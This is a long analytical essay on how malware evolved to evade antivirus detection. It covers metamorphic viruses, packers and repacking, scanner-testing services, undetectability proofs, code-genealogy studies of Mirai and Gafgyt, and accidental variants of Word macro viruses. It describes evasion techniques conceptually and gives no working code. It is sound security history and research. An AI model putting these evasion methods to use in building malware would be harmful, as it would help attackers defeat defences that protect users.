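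Sharma and Sahay date the first metamorphic virus to 1998, but Ször and Ferrie mention earlier ones for DOS. In their account, the complexity of DOS viruses peaked in 1996 with Ply, which rearranged its own code. By then Windows was replacing DOS, and virus writers went back to simpler methods because they had to learn to infect a different kind of program file. Two early Windows viruses, Mad and Zombie, used the same technique as Cascade. Another, Memorial, could build 96 different decryption routines, and Marburg and HPS were the first with fully polymorphic engines designed for Windows. In December 1998 a virus writer called Vecna produced Regswap, which Sharma and Sahay count as the first metamorphic virus.

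As traits, encryption and polymorphism thus outlasted the DOS virus lineages that introduced them, because virus writers built them again for Windows. The order in which the techniques appeared on Windows may simply reflect how hard each was to write on an unfamiliar system. It does not confirm that each technique was a response to the detection of the last, because antivirus companies already knew how to deal with encrypted viruses when the first Windows ones appeared.

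Early metamorphic viruses could produce many variants, but they left enough code unchanged for scanners to detect them. Regswap kept the same instructions and changed only which processor registers they used, so a scan string with wildcards could still match it. Ghost, which researchers discovered in May 2000, shuffled the order of its ten subroutines. This allowed 3,628,800 orderings, but the code inside each subroutine stayed the same, so ordinary scan strings could detect the virus.

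Later viruses of 2000 were harder to detect. Evol replaced instructions with equivalent ones and put useless ones between them. Zperm scattered its instructions and linked them with jumps, which it added and removed in each generation. Ször and Ferrie say that no search string could find Zperm in a file or in memory. Its engine was available to other virus writers, and in October 2000 two of them used the engine and Zperm's source code to make Bistro. Metamorphism therefore spread partly through a shared tool, as polymorphism had.

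There is some evidence that Bistro was written to counter emulators. It could start with a block of do-nothing code that might repeat millions of times, which wasted an emulator's time, and it is hard to think of another use for this. Nachenberg had described the same weakness of emulators in 1997, but we can't tell from the dates whether Bistro's writers had read him.

Bistro also sometimes rewrote a stretch of code in the programs it infected. If one of those programs was a worm, the change could stop the scan string for that worm from matching. For the worm's lineage, this would be accidental variation, even though Bistro's authors had written the routine that caused it. Ször and Ferrie warned that a virus using this method on other malware could produce an endless supply of undetectable variants with no further human help, but they did not report having seen this happen.

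Ször and Ferrie considered Zmist even more advanced. It was created by a Russian virus writer who used the name Zombie. Zmist took a program apart, spread its own code among the pieces and put everything back together, instead of attaching itself to one end. The virus was therefore no longer in one predictable place where a scanner could look for it. Even so, Ször and Ferrie give methods for detecting metamorphic viruses, such as looking for changes in a file's structure and following the program's behaviour in an emulator.

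### Repacking and the Storm Worm

A packer compresses a program into a smaller file that unpacks itself when opened. According to Help Net Security, malware authors first used packers when disks were small and connections slow, because a Trojan horse had to be compact. Packing also happened to make malware harder to recognise. When an author revises a few lines of a program, most of its bytes stay the same, and an old scan string may still match. If the author then packs the program, even a one-byte revision produces a completely different sequence of bytes.

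One of the most common ways of hiding malware seems to have started as a way of saving space. Malware writers could have kept using packers because packed programs lasted longer, because they noticed that scanners missed these programs, or because they still wanted small files. The purpose of later packers is clearer, because many added features that made files harder to unpack and analyse but did nothing to save space.

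Help Net Security also attributes the decline of polymorphism after the DOS era to the amount of work it takes, which is worthwhile only if the malware copies itself. By 2007, most malware programs were Trojan horses, which don't copy themselves. According to the survey, the remaining users of polymorphism mostly wanted to show off their skill.

Distributors of Trojan horses could use repacking instead. The best-known early example was the Storm Worm, which began to spread in January 2007. Despite its name, it was mainly a Trojan horse that people installed after opening an email attachment or following a link. Its operators' servers kept supplying newly packed versions, so a scan string for one batch could soon be out of date.

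A polymorphic virus carries its engine with it, so an analyst who captures one copy can study the engine and work out what else it can produce. With repacking, the analyst gets only the finished copy, because the software that made it stays on the distributor's server. The difference matters for selection as well as detection, since what happens to repacked copies on infected computers can affect later ones only if the distributor learns of it and changes the next batch. Storm's repacking is authored variation because its operators set it up, even though their machines produced the individual versions. Evading scan strings is the natural explanation for repacking so often, but this too is an inference from what the servers did.

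### Testing malware before release

Distributors can also test which versions scanners miss before releasing them, rather than learning this from infected computers. The evidence of motive is much stronger for this kind of testing. Scan4You, a service that ran from 2009 to 2016, charged malware authors to check their files against various antivirus products. Legitimate sites that run many scanners share the files they receive with antivirus companies, but Scan4You promised not to. In September 2018 the US Department of Justice announced that a federal court in Virginia had sentenced Scan4You's operator, Ruslans Bondars, to 14 years in prison. The department said the service had thousands of users, one of whom used it to test malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from shoppers in the United States.

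In May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized a similar service called AVCheck. They also took down sites that sold "crypting", criminals' term for wrapping malware so that scanners don't recognise it. A customer can use crypting to produce new versions of malware and a checking service to see which ones get past the scanners.

Malware authors do the selecting here, in a process that closely resembles Darwin's methodical selection. Scanners determine the result of each test, but they don't remove anything from anyone's computer.

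Screening makes the historical record harder to interpret. Suppose a distributor makes twenty versions of a program, finds that scanners detect nineteen, and releases the other one. Antivirus companies see one new program that their products miss. It looks like the work of a skilful author, although the author may not have known which version would succeed. The nineteen failures leave no trace outside the distributor's computer, so a Price equation that counted only released malware would omit them. To estimate how much of the improvement came from this kind of selection, we would have to know how many versions distributors threw away.

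### Why removal can never be complete

Cohen, whose definition of a virus became standard, also proved that no program can correctly decide whether every other program is a virus. If a perfect detector existed, somebody could write a program that contains the detector, runs it on itself and spreads only if the result is "not a virus". The program would be harmless if the detector classified it as a virus and would spread if the detector classified it as harmless, so a perfect detector can't exist.

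This leaves open the possibility that each particular virus has its own perfect detector. Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, ruled this out by describing a single virus that no detector can identify without error. Each copy contains a subroutine, runs it on itself and spreads only if the result is "not infected". When it spreads, it can replace the subroutine with any other code. For any proposed detector, some program of this form has that detector as its subroutine. The detector is wrong about that program either way, because the program spreads if it isn't flagged, which makes it a copy of the virus, and doesn't spread if it is flagged, which means it isn't one.

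The proof requires only that such a copy be possible. A virus that filled in the subroutine at random would almost never produce a working scanner, let alone the same scanner as the one on the next computer it reached.

Real scanners have the easier task of finding copies of a virus that an analyst has already studied. In *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete* (2003), Spinellis showed that even this can be very hard to do perfectly. He described a virus that carries a counter, a mark and a logical formula with N true-or-false variables. Each generation tests one of the 2ᴺ combinations of values, sets the mark if that combination makes the formula true, and adds one to the counter.

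For example, the formula "x or y, and not x" is true for only one of its four combinations of values, x false and y true, so the virus carries the mark after four generations. With the formula "x and not x", no generation would ever set the mark. To determine whether a marked program could be a descendant of the original virus, a detector has to check whether any combination makes the formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method that always solves such problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

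The difficulty grows with the number of variables, but so does the time the virus needs to produce the marked copy. With 60 variables, it would take more than a billion billion generations, which no actual lineage would reach. Spinellis described a quick way around the problem, which is to flag every program that carries the virus's copying routine and ignore the mark. This would occasionally flag a program that wasn't a descendant, but users can tolerate a rare false alarm. He was less confident about the future, and asked whether metamorphic viruses might eventually leave scanners with either too many false alarms or too many misses.

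Augusto's working paper *Metamorphism* (2026) goes further and concludes that somebody could construct a virus whose copies no algorithm can reliably recognise. It treats the possible forms of a virus as sentences in a language and the engine that produces them as its grammar. A polymorphic virus uses one grammar, while a "pure" metamorphic virus also changes the grammar from copy to copy. Van Wijngaarden grammars can describe this because they have two levels, and rules on one level can generate an unlimited number of rules on the other. For some of these grammars, no algorithm can always decide whether a given sentence belongs to the language.

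The general mathematics of grammars doesn't fully establish that conclusion. Some two-level grammars produce undecidable languages and others produce very simple ones, so someone still has to show that a working virus could have an undecidable one. Augusto offers an example to show how easy it is to build a grammar with an unsolvable decision problem. But the language in that example contains only the letter "a", so checking whether something belongs to it is trivial. The grammar can arrive at that letter in an unlimited number of ways.

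Augusto also calls metamorphic viruses the most successful in circulation but gives no infection figures. Ször and Ferrie, who did study such viruses, wrote that those for DOS had never become a significant problem for users. If somebody did build an undecidable virus, a scanner might still catch it as Spinellis suggests, by flagging a larger and simpler set of programs that includes every copy.

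All four results concern what can exist, and none describes a process that would lead malware to the undetectable forms, whether by random change or by an author's effort. Ordinary detection failures probably mattered much more in the history of malware, such as those of the scanners that still missed 1260 two years after it appeared.

### Order, authorship and survival

The chronology shows roughly which techniques came first and leaves little doubt that people wrote them, but it is less informative about causes. In *Computer Virus-AntiVirus Co-evolution*, Nachenberg (2000) named two main sources of new kinds of virus: progress in antivirus software and the arrival of popular new computing platforms, which virus writers wanted to exploit regardless of antivirus scanners.

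Even where antivirus software seems to have caused a change, the record often can't show how. Skulason noticed in 1990 that very few viruses still used the standard DOS request to stay in memory, because monitoring programs had started to watch for it. Virus writers may have read about those programs and stopped using the request, or the viruses that used it may have died out while others survived. Skulason's observation fits both explanations, but only the second involves selection among lineages.

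Histories of malware also concentrate on the first program to do something new, whether or not it succeeded. Whale, a huge and elaborate virus of 1990, took some researchers weeks to analyze. It became famous, but it usually crashed the computer, and about two dozen scan strings were enough to detect it. Apparition, an early Windows virus, carried its own source code and rewrote and recompiled itself wherever it found a compiler. Ször and Ferrie report that it never became a major problem.

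In 1997, seven years after Skulason's analysis of 1260, Nachenberg still called polymorphic viruses a small minority. Polymorphism may not have given its lineages a large and lasting advantage. But virus writers were also producing plain viruses by the thousand, which would have kept the polymorphic share low even if each polymorphic virus had lasted much longer. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how long plain and polymorphic viruses released in the same years stayed in circulation.

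## Code comparisons: how much was copied between malware authors

A technique that helps malware avoid removal can spread when later versions of a program keep it, when another author copies it, or when authors buy it as a tool or service. The programs' code is better evidence of which route was most common than the dates of famous viruses, because two people who solve the same problem separately rarely write long stretches of identical code.

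### How researchers reconstruct descent

The easiest comparison uses source code, the text that a programmer writes. *MASCOT* (2025) describes a collection of 6,032 Windows malware programs from GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The researchers who assembled it reviewed the programs by hand and built family trees by looking for code that one program had reused from another.

Most malware authors don't publish their source code, so researchers usually have only the compiled program, which consists of instructions for the processor. Compiling removes the programmer's comments and often the names of functions, the separate routines that make up a program. It also turns the same source code into different instructions for different processors.

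In *Lines of Malicious Code*, Lindorfer, Di Federico and colleagues compared compiled programs by structure. They divided each function into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that can be entered only at the start and left only at the end, and mapped the possible jumps between them. They then searched for matching groups of ten blocks. This method can find matches despite some disguises, such as reordered instructions, that would defeat a scan string.

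In an invented example, three programs, A, B and C, have ten functions each. A and B share eight functions, B and C share six, and A and C share five, all of which are also in B. The Jaccard index, a common measure of similarity, divides the number of functions two programs share by the number of distinct functions across both. A and B have 12 distinct functions between them, so their similarity is 8/12, or 67%.

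| Pair | Shared functions | Similarity | Shared functions without the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 67% | 3 |
| B and C | 6 | 43% | 1 |
| A and C | 5 | 33% | 0 |

To draw a tree, we join the most similar pairs first and leave out any link that would close a loop. This gives A–B–C. The tree has no direction, so any of the three could be the ancestor of the other two. Knowing when each program was first found helps, but a program may circulate for years before anybody notices it.

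Suppose the five functions found in all three programs come from a standard library, a set of ready-made routines that programmers use for common tasks. Without them, A and B still share three functions, but C shares only one with B and none with A. C may be largely unrelated to the other two, although it looked like a close relative in the first tree.

### The Mirai leak

*The Tangled Genealogy of IoT Malware* (Cozzi, Vervier and colleagues) presents family trees for 93,652 malicious programs that run on Internet of Things devices, such as routers and cameras. People submitted these files between January 2015 and August 2018 to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many scanners, and at least five scanners flagged each one. Few of the files were packed, and a simple tool could unpack those that were.

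Library code was the main difficulty, because about 94% of the programs contained their own copy of the libraries they used, so unrelated programs could look alike. Roughly half still had their function names, which allowed the researchers to find the library code and discard it. They used these programs to identify matching functions in the ones without names. This method could miss a real relationship, for example if two programs without function names shared a function that no program with names contained.

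The Gafgyt, Mirai and Tsunami families dominated the results. Gafgyt shared 115 functions with Mirai and 189 with Tsunami, while Mirai and Tsunami shared 63. Some Tsunami variants contained so many routines copied from Mirai that they appeared on Mirai's side of the tree. All three families had source code online. VPNFilter, which attackers used in targeted campaigns, had no overlap with the main components of these families.

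*LLM-assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis* (2026) names Satori and Okiru among the many variants that followed the leak of Mirai's source code in September 2016. In Cozzi and colleagues' collection, 363 files date from before October 2016, compared with about 7,800 a month in 2018. The leak probably contributed to this rise, but Mirai's outbreak came at almost the same time, and researchers were also setting up more decoy devices, which caught more malware. Gafgyt, which was older than Mirai, made up half of the collection, and Mirai 36%.

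Leaked source code provides more direct evidence of copying. Cozzi and colleagues searched the web for the function names they had recovered. One Russian website alone had source code for 76 variants of Gafgyt and 50 of Mirai. About half of the programs in the collection matched some of the source code they found, but only 740, less than 1%, matched all of it. Many authors seem to have started with public code and changed it. The proportion of copied code is harder to estimate, since a program could count as a partial match even if most of it was new.

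The researchers also counted variants, treating programs with the same set of function names as one variant.

| Family | Possible variants | Variants confirmed from source code | Average time over which a variant appeared on VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gafgyt | 1,428 | 140 | 283 days |
| Mirai | 386 | 57 | 103 days |
| Tsunami | 210 | 27 | 422 days |

The figures in the first column may be too high, because renaming one function was enough to create a new variant. Cozzi and colleagues describe the variants of quickly evolving families like Gafgyt and Mirai as short-lived. Mirai's variants may seem short-lived partly because the collection ended in August 2018. They multiplied that year, so many of them had little time to reappear.

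Most of the copying that the researchers describe had little to do with avoiding removal. One smaller family, Dnsamp, shared random-number and checksum functions with the larger ones. Tsunami variants kept the same core code for flooding targets with traffic and contacting their operators. Cozzi and colleagues also note that these devices may be unable to run antivirus software comparable to that on desktops. Their study is strong evidence that malware authors copy one another, but much weaker evidence that they copy ways to evade scanners.

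*The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) reports that many Mirai variants were competing for the same vulnerable devices soon after the leak. The variants later differed in the security holes they used, their defences and the regions where they were concentrated. Böck and colleagues followed two of the most popular descendants, Hajime and Mozi, for more than eight months and concluded that no single botnet was typical any longer. Such competition could make some variants last longer than others even if no scanner ever removed one.

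### What changed from one update to the next

A family tree of Mirai variants mixes the work of many people. Lindorfer and colleagues wanted to see how one operator's malware changed, so they used malware that updates itself. They chose 16 samples from 11 Windows families and ran each for about 15 minutes roughly once a day, letting it fetch new versions from its operator's server. Between September 2011 and April 2012, they collected 381 distinct files. The resulting sequences of versions are good evidence of descent, because each new version came through the update system of the previous one.

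Most updates were small. The code shared by consecutive versions averaged between 66% and 95% of their combined code, depending on the sample. For the six samples of ZeuS, a program that steals banking details, the averages were 91% to 94%. But small changes added up, and after several months some programs were very different from the version the researchers had started with. Updates were also occasionally large, and one to a family called Llac added about 50,000 basic blocks not found in any earlier version.

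The researchers also checked every file with 43 antivirus engines. In some families, the operators seemed to release a new version as soon as scanners detected the old one. Their example is Kelihos, which had eight distinct files in 56 days. When more engines began to detect one file, another appeared that few of them detected.

This looks like guided variation in response to removal, but the timing is not conclusive. More scanners detect a file as it ages, so an operator who released a new version every week without checking any scanner would also seem to be responding to detection. Lindorfer and colleagues also mention other reasons for updates, such as new ways to make money and new security measures on banking websites.

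In Price equation terms, these comparisons measure change within lineages. They can't measure selection among lineages, because the researchers left out samples that never updated and dropped those that lost contact with their server for more than two weeks. The data therefore lacked most programs that had stopped changing or died out.

### How often distributors repacked the same program

Repacking can produce new files much faster than programmers can write new code. *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, by Caballero, Grier and colleagues, measured repacking among services that install other people's malware for a fee, which was $100 to $180 per thousand installations in the most sought-after countries. The researchers wrote programs that imitated the services' downloaders and used them to request malware from four services between August 2010 and February 2011.

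Researchers downloaded more than a million files, of which 9,153 were distinct. To see which were versions of the same malware, the researchers ran the files in isolation and grouped them by their network traffic, which doesn't change when a distributor repacks a program. In August 2010, malware families changed their files on average at least once every 11 days. For the ten families downloaded most often, the average was 6.5 days.

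| Family | Purpose | Distinct files in August 2010 | Average days between changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitysuite | Fake antivirus software | 100 | 0.37 |
| Hiloti | Installing other malware | 43 | 0.76 |
| Rustock | Sending spam | 15 | 2.12 |
| Nuseek | Faking clicks on adverts | 2 | 14.08 |

These averages leave out kits, malware that criminals can buy and customise. With a kit, two different files might come from unconnected customers rather than from one customer who had repacked the program.

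A service called Zlob went further and repacked its downloader for every request. When the researchers requested it 27 times in a row, they received 27 different files, all working and the same size. Zlob's server evidently made new files whether or not scanners had detected the earlier ones.

Counts of new malware files are a poor guide to how much new malware people wrote. Lindorfer and colleagues cite a Panda Labs figure of 73,000 new samples a day in 2011, and say that most were clearly repacked or slightly updated versions of older malware.

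Caballero and colleagues treat the rate of repacking as a sign of how much distributors worried about scan strings. That seems reasonable, since a scanner could block an installation at any stage and cost somebody money. But a distributor who repacks twice a day may have automated the job, and may repack just as often when no scanner is close to detecting the program.

### Telling the three routes apart

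Code comparison can often distinguish descent from borrowing. If most of a program matches an older one, somebody probably modified the older program, but if only one part matches, somebody probably copied that part into a different program. *MalTree* (2026) gives examples of both among Mirai's relatives. Okiru has an 82% overlap with Mirai, which suggests that it is a modified copy, whereas RapperBot borrowed Mirai's code for guessing passwords.

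There is no sharp line between a heavily modified descendant and a new program with a lot of borrowed code. If an author keeps half of Mirai and writes the rest, the result could count as either. The classification matters for the Price equation, because a new program has no parent lineage.

It is much harder to tell whether shared code was inherited from older malware or bought. In *Tracking the IoT Botnet's Bloodline*, Jeon, Kim and Lim (2025) compared the functions of Rebirth Reborn, a bot they detected in January 2025, with those of older malware. They traced its descent from Gafgyt through two 2018 versions of a bot called Demon and a 2020 bot called Rebirth. Four of the malicious functions in the later version of Demon differed somewhat from those in Rebirth Reborn, and the rest were identical.

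Every sample in the Demon and Rebirth families contained the signature of somebody called Self-Rep-NeTiS, and Jeon and colleagues conclude that this person wrote them all. But Self-Rep-NeTiS had reportedly sold all the source code and left the business around 2022, and Rebirth Reborn reappeared in late 2024. Jeon and colleagues accept that somebody else may have been running it by then. A buyer who compiled the code unchanged would have produced the same functions and signature, so the family tree would look the same whoever was responsible.

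Purchased packers are even harder to trace by comparing code. Caballero and colleagues report that both the installation services and their customers used packers sold by other people. Lindorfer and colleagues cite job advertisements on Russian forums that offered developers of such tools $2,000 to $5,000 a month. Researchers have to unpack programs before comparing them, which removes the code the packer added. Two unrelated programs with the same packer will then correctly look unrelated, but the comparison will not show that their distributors had adopted the same way of evading scanners.

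Securitysuite shows how easily a distributor could add or drop a bought technique. Some of its files could detect the simulated computers that analysts use, and others could not. The distributor switched between the two kinds during August 2010. Caballero and colleagues suggest that it may have used two ready-made packers, only one of which had this feature. If so, a file had the trait because of the packer used on it, and didn't inherit it from an earlier version.

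Antivirus companies looked for the unpacking code that known packers leave in malware, so unrelated programs that shared a packer could become detectable all at once, as with the Mutation Engine. Finding the same packer on two programs shows that both distributors used it, but not whether they bought it, copied it or hired the same person.

### What can imitate or hide copying

Library code can make programs look more or less closely related than they are. Cozzi and colleagues had to remove it because it made unrelated programs look alike. *MalTree* compared the lists of functions that programs import from libraries or make available to other programs. A program that contains its own copy of a library doesn't need to import that library's functions, so its list can differ greatly from that of a close relative. *MalTree* gives this as part of the reason it measured little overlap between Mirai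 and its descendant MooBot, even though MooBot's function names show that it came from Mirai.

A tree can also show the wrong order of descent. *MalTree* lists Bashlite and Gafgyt as two of Mirai's five descendants. According to Jeon and colleagues, these are two names for one family, which appeared in August 2014, two years before Mirai. The family may share code with Mirai, but it can't have descended from Mirai if it existed first. Later versions of Gafgyt could still have borrowed from Mirai, in which case code would have passed in both directions.

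Programmers may also write similar code independently, especially short routines that do a standard job. Two programmers who need the same checksum may write nearly the same function, or copy it from a textbook. The functions Dnsamp shares with larger families are standard routines of this kind, so they are weaker evidence of copying than an unusual routine would be.

Code comparisons can also lead to the opposite mistake, greatly underestimating how much malware authors learned from one another, and this is probably more important for the history of evasion. Some authors borrowed the idea of Washburn's 1260 but not its code. A code comparison would find nothing in common between their viruses and 1260, so it would treat them as independent inventions.

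Collections of source code, by contrast, are likely to overstate copying. A collection like that of *MASCOT* contains only programs that their authors published or somebody leaked, and these are the easiest to copy. Reuse is probably less common among authors who keep their code private, but their programs are the hardest to check. For example, Cozzi and colleagues couldn't identify variants of VPNFilter because all its files lacked function names.

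These methods are also better at finding differences than at explaining them. Cozzi and colleagues found thousands of small differences within the variants they had identified. Some may be deliberate, but compiling the same source code with different settings can also alter many instructions. If two copies differ by a single instruction, the comparison doesn't show whether an author, a compiler or an error caused the difference.

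## Field reports of viruses that changed by accident

Antivirus researchers sometimes saw errors change viruses already in circulation, which is better evidence of accidental variation than code comparison. Their best reports concern the Word macro viruses of the 1990s. Muttik (1999), in *Macro Viruses*, names damaged copies as the main source of new macro viruses in 1997 and 1998. If antivirus removal ever selected among variants that nobody wrote, these viruses are the most likely place to find evidence of it.

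### Brittle machine code and tolerant macros

Ray's argument about brittleness concerned machine code, the instructions that a processor runs directly. In *Mushy Mutating Macros*, David Chess, who studied viruses at IBM, compares machine code to an eggshell and macros to a lump of clay. Machine-code viruses are especially brittle because they tend to be small and tightly written, so nearly every byte matters.

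The Frodo virus is an exception. It has a bug that occasionally corrupts part of its payload, the part of a virus that does something other than copying. The payload is meant to overwrite the hard disk's boot record, but in a damaged copy it only freezes the computer. Damaged copies still spread well because the payload seldom runs.

Most macro viruses rely on macros that Word runs automatically, such as AutoOpen, which runs whenever someone opens the document containing it. In a typical infection, as Muttik describes it, this macro copies the whole virus into the global template, a settings file that Word loads each time it starts. The virus then copies itself from the template into other documents.

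Much of a macro virus can be damaged without stopping this cycle. Macros may contain comments, which do nothing, and many viruses have whole macros that play no part in copying. The spreading code itself often appears several times, once for each user action that triggers it, such as opening or saving a file. In *Macro Virus Identification Problems*, Bontchev suspects that virus writers did this out of laziness rather than foresight, because pasting the same code into every macro was easier than making the macros share it. Many viruses also included an instruction to continue after an error, so Word skipped damaged lines.

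### NPAD and Word's copying errors

Muttik traced the damage to faulty routines for copying macros in Word 6.0. If an error interrupted the copying, for example because somebody took out a floppy disk too soon, Word could garble part of the new copy without warning. A garbled virus that still worked passed on the damage whenever it spread.

Virus Bulletin (1996) reported that NPAD was spreading rapidly that November. The virus tolerated corruption well because about half of its 100 lines were a payload that rarely ran. Chess counts more than 70 variants, virtually all of them caused by simple corruption. The surviving copy of his article is undated, but he probably wrote it before October 1999. By then, Muttik put the number of variants at about 200 and attributed all but the original to corruption.

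These variants differed from one another and passed on their differences. They must also have differed in success, since a copy with fatal damage to its spreading code left no descendants. That is selection, but it didn't involve scanners. Some variants may also have lasted longer because scanners missed them, but neither Chess nor Muttik gives figures to show this. The number of variants isn't evidence of an advantage either, because a common virus copies itself more often and so has more chances for copying errors.

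### Rapi and the loss of macros in stages

The macro virus Rapi lost macros because of a bug in its own code. An infected document at first contained seven of its macros, but the virus failed to copy some of them when the user chose Save rather than Save As. The reduced set could still spread, but it almost immediately lost more macros, leaving a stable form with only three in each document. Researchers named the two reduced forms Rapi.A1 and Rapi.A2.

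Bontchev says that new variants of Rapi appeared relatively often, but he doesn't report how well they spread. Even if the smallest form had become common, that would not show it had an advantage. In an invented example, 100 documents contain the full form, and each infected document infects one more every week. A tenth of the full form's new copies come out reduced, and nobody removes any copies. After three weeks there are 800 infected documents, about 14% of them with the reduced form. This share keeps rising because full copies sometimes produce reduced ones, but the reverse never happens. Both forms multiply equally fast, so the whole rise belongs in the Price equation's term for change within lineages.

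### Variants created by removal

The Dzt virus consists of two macros, and either can spread without the other. Soon after the discovery of the original, Dzt.A, Bontchev's team found a one-macro form, Dzt.B. They then found that many antivirus programs would create Dzt.B under certain conditions.

Dzt.B could arise on a computer that already had Concept, an older and very common macro virus. Dzt stores macros named FileSave and FileSaveAs in the global template, and its FileSaveAs overwrites Concept's macro of the same name. An antivirus program that detects Concept but not Dzt finds Concept's scan string and deletes Concept's four usual macros by name, which removes Dzt's FileSaveAs. Dzt's FileSave remains and continues to spread as Dzt.B.

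Here the removal of one virus produced a variant of another. The remaining macro survived because Concept had no macro of the same name. But an antivirus program that doesn't know Dzt would miss both forms of it on other computers, so Dzt.B had no advantage over Dzt.A there. Bontchev doesn't say which of the two became more common, or how many of the infections with Dzt.B began this way. His company's product identified every macro exactly, so he had a commercial reason to stress the failures of cruder products, but he describes the sequence in enough detail that other researchers could have checked it.

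Users could create variants too. The Johnny virus includes a macro called vGojohnny, which contains only a comment from the virus writer. Chess points out that a user who notices the strange name and deletes the macro to remove the infection leaves a working virus behind. A scanner that looks for vGojohnny will have trouble with the new form. Muttik reports that such remnants were very common in Word 6.0, sometimes because of careless antivirus tools and sometimes because Word crashed while copying. Most of them could no longer spread.

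Antivirus makers could avoid creating new variants by being more cautious, but caution slowed removal. Bontchev recommends that a scanner remove the macros it recognises only if the document contains no unfamiliar ones. If it does contain any, the scanner should leave all the macros in place and ask the user to send in a sample. Chess says that a good antivirus program often couldn't confidently repair a document if the virus in it had changed, because it couldn't distinguish random damage from a new payload.

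An altered copy could therefore stay on a computer longer than an ordinary one, even after a scanner had detected a problem. Accidental variants would then have faced less removal pressure than their parents. This follows quite directly from how the products worked, but neither researcher measured it, and an alarmed user could always delete the document.

### Macros taken from other programs

Most macro viruses copied their macros by name. If another program had stored its own macro under one of those names, the virus copied that macro instead. Antivirus researchers called this snatching. Some variants of the Showoff virus, for example, have a macro that originally belonged to the Rapi virus.

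Viruses also copied macros from antivirus software. Microsoft's ScanProt, a tool for removing the Concept virus, was a set of macros. One of Bontchev's customers ran it on a computer infected with Cebu, a virus whose inexperienced author had made it copy every macro in a document rather than only its own. ScanProt did not recognise Cebu, which then spread ScanProt's macros through all the customer's documents. Muttik says in the next instalment of *Macro Viruses* that many known viruses had arisen from similar mixtures with ScanProt.

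The CAP virus is the closest example of accidental variation helping malware to last. It was written by a 14-year-old in Venezuela and spread around the world within weeks. He designed it to work in any language version of Word, so the number of its macros and some of their names depended on the computer. He also tried to stop it from picking up other people's macros, but an oddity of Word's macro language made this fail. The virus could lose or replace most of its macros and still spread, as long as it kept the main one and at least one other that called it.

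Bontchev reports that most antivirus products couldn't handle CAP properly for many months, and he thinks this gave it more time to spread. His explanation is plausible, but it is an expert's judgment rather than a comparison of survival rates. He also gives two other reasons for CAP's success. It worked in every language, and it didn't make Word insist on saving documents in the template folder, a symptom that gave away many other macro viruses. Much of CAP's variability was also deliberate. Bontchev doesn't report that copies with snatched macros outlasted copies without them, so any advantage belonged to CAP as a whole.

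### Viruses converted by Office 97

Office 97, which Microsoft introduced in January 1997, changed viruses much more drastically. When somebody opened an old document, its version of Word automatically translated the macros, including any viruses, into a new macro language, usually without the user noticing. A translated virus followed roughly the same steps as the original, but Word stored it in such a different form that the old scan strings no longer matched. Antivirus companies took months to produce software that could handle the new documents at all.

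Some translated viruses could get past existing scanners, but Bontchev, in *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion*, found little sign that this was enough for them to take over. By July 1998, only 94 translated viruses had come from the 2,143 known Word viruses in the old language. Just five of the 94 were reliably in circulation, according to the previous month's WildList, a list of viruses that users had encountered.

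This isn't a fair test of how much escaping a scanner helps a virus spread, because translated viruses faced obstacles that the originals did not. Word 97 blocked the translation of several of the most widespread viruses, including NPAD, although early test versions did not. Viruses with encrypted macros stopped working after translation. Microsoft also released an update that prevented translated viruses from spreading in Word 97. Bontchev thought translated viruses were uncommon mainly because fewer people used Office 97 than Microsoft claimed. The case does show that a virus can change almost everything a scanner looks for and still not become common.

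Corruption became very rare in Office 97, according to Muttik, and users' own changes replaced it as the most common source of new variants. The software included an editor that made it easy to open a virus and change its code. People often did this to disable the virus, but most of the edited versions could still spread. Although these changes were deliberate, they weren't meant to improve the virus or get it past a scanner, so for the question of selection they are closer to accidents than to authored variation.

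### Accidental variants outside Word

Chess thought that machine-code viruses hardly ever survived an accidental change. One exception seems to be a damaged version of the Windows virus CIH. Iliopoulos and colleagues say most scanners missed it. One of the three, Péter Ször, worked for Symantec, so they were well placed to know about such a case.

This is the most specific report of scanners missing a working virus that nobody had deliberately changed. But Iliopoulos and colleagues don't name or date the variant, and they give no infection figures, so it may have spread widely or reached only a few machines. The antivirus company F-Secure lists four close variants of CIH, but three of them have version numbers, which suggests that somebody wrote them.

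Two malicious programs can also combine by accident. Some viruses infect any program they find, including a worm on the same computer. If the infected worm then sends out copies of itself, the virus spreads with them. Bitdefender's *Viruses, Worms Escape Control to Breed Unpredictable New Computer Threat* (2012) reports 40,000 such combinations among 10 million infected files, or 0.4%. The company found a virus called Virtob in several other malicious programs, including the old worm Mydoom.

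Bitdefender thought most of these combinations had probably arisen spontaneously. But a Trend Micro engineer said it was unclear whether anybody had created them intentionally, according to Silicon UK's *Malware Infected Malware Challenges Antivirus Detection*. The figure of 40,000 counts files, so it doesn't show how many separate accidents there were. One infected worm could have produced thousands of the files by copying itself.

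Iliopoulos and colleagues say that scanners don't always recognise a worm after a virus has infected it, and that the combination helps both to survive. The survival claim, unlike the observation about scanners, needs a comparison with uninfected worms, which they don't provide. The virus might just as well shorten the worm's life, because it gives scanners a second program to recognise.

### Chess's two examples of selection

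Chess did think that macro viruses could evolve in the field. In his first example, a widely used antivirus program detects only one of Dzt's two macros, so the complete virus starts to die out. Then an accident destroys the detected macro on one computer, and the other macro spreads from there unnoticed. It does better than the complete virus until the antivirus company updates its product.

His second example is an imaginary virus with two macros. One spreads the virus, and the other, named AutoClose, displays a silly message whenever somebody closes a document in March. The message alerts users, who install antivirus software that removes many copies of the virus every March. One February, somebody with an infected computer installs a harmless package of macros that has its own AutoClose, which overwrites the virus's version. The virus then spreads with the harmless macro, and this new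 strain no longer displays the message that alerted users.

The individual steps are realistic, since Dzt could split in two and viruses did pick up innocent macros. Chess introduces the Dzt example by saying that researchers had already seen some crude evolutionary effects, but the effect they had seen was the splitting. The rest of the example is hypothetical, including the antivirus program that detects one macro.

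The imaginary virus in the March example may illustrate the more durable kind of selection. A variant that no longer displays a message remains harder for users to notice even after the next scanner update. Losing a conspicuous payload could therefore help a lineage for years, although scanners could still detect its spreading code.

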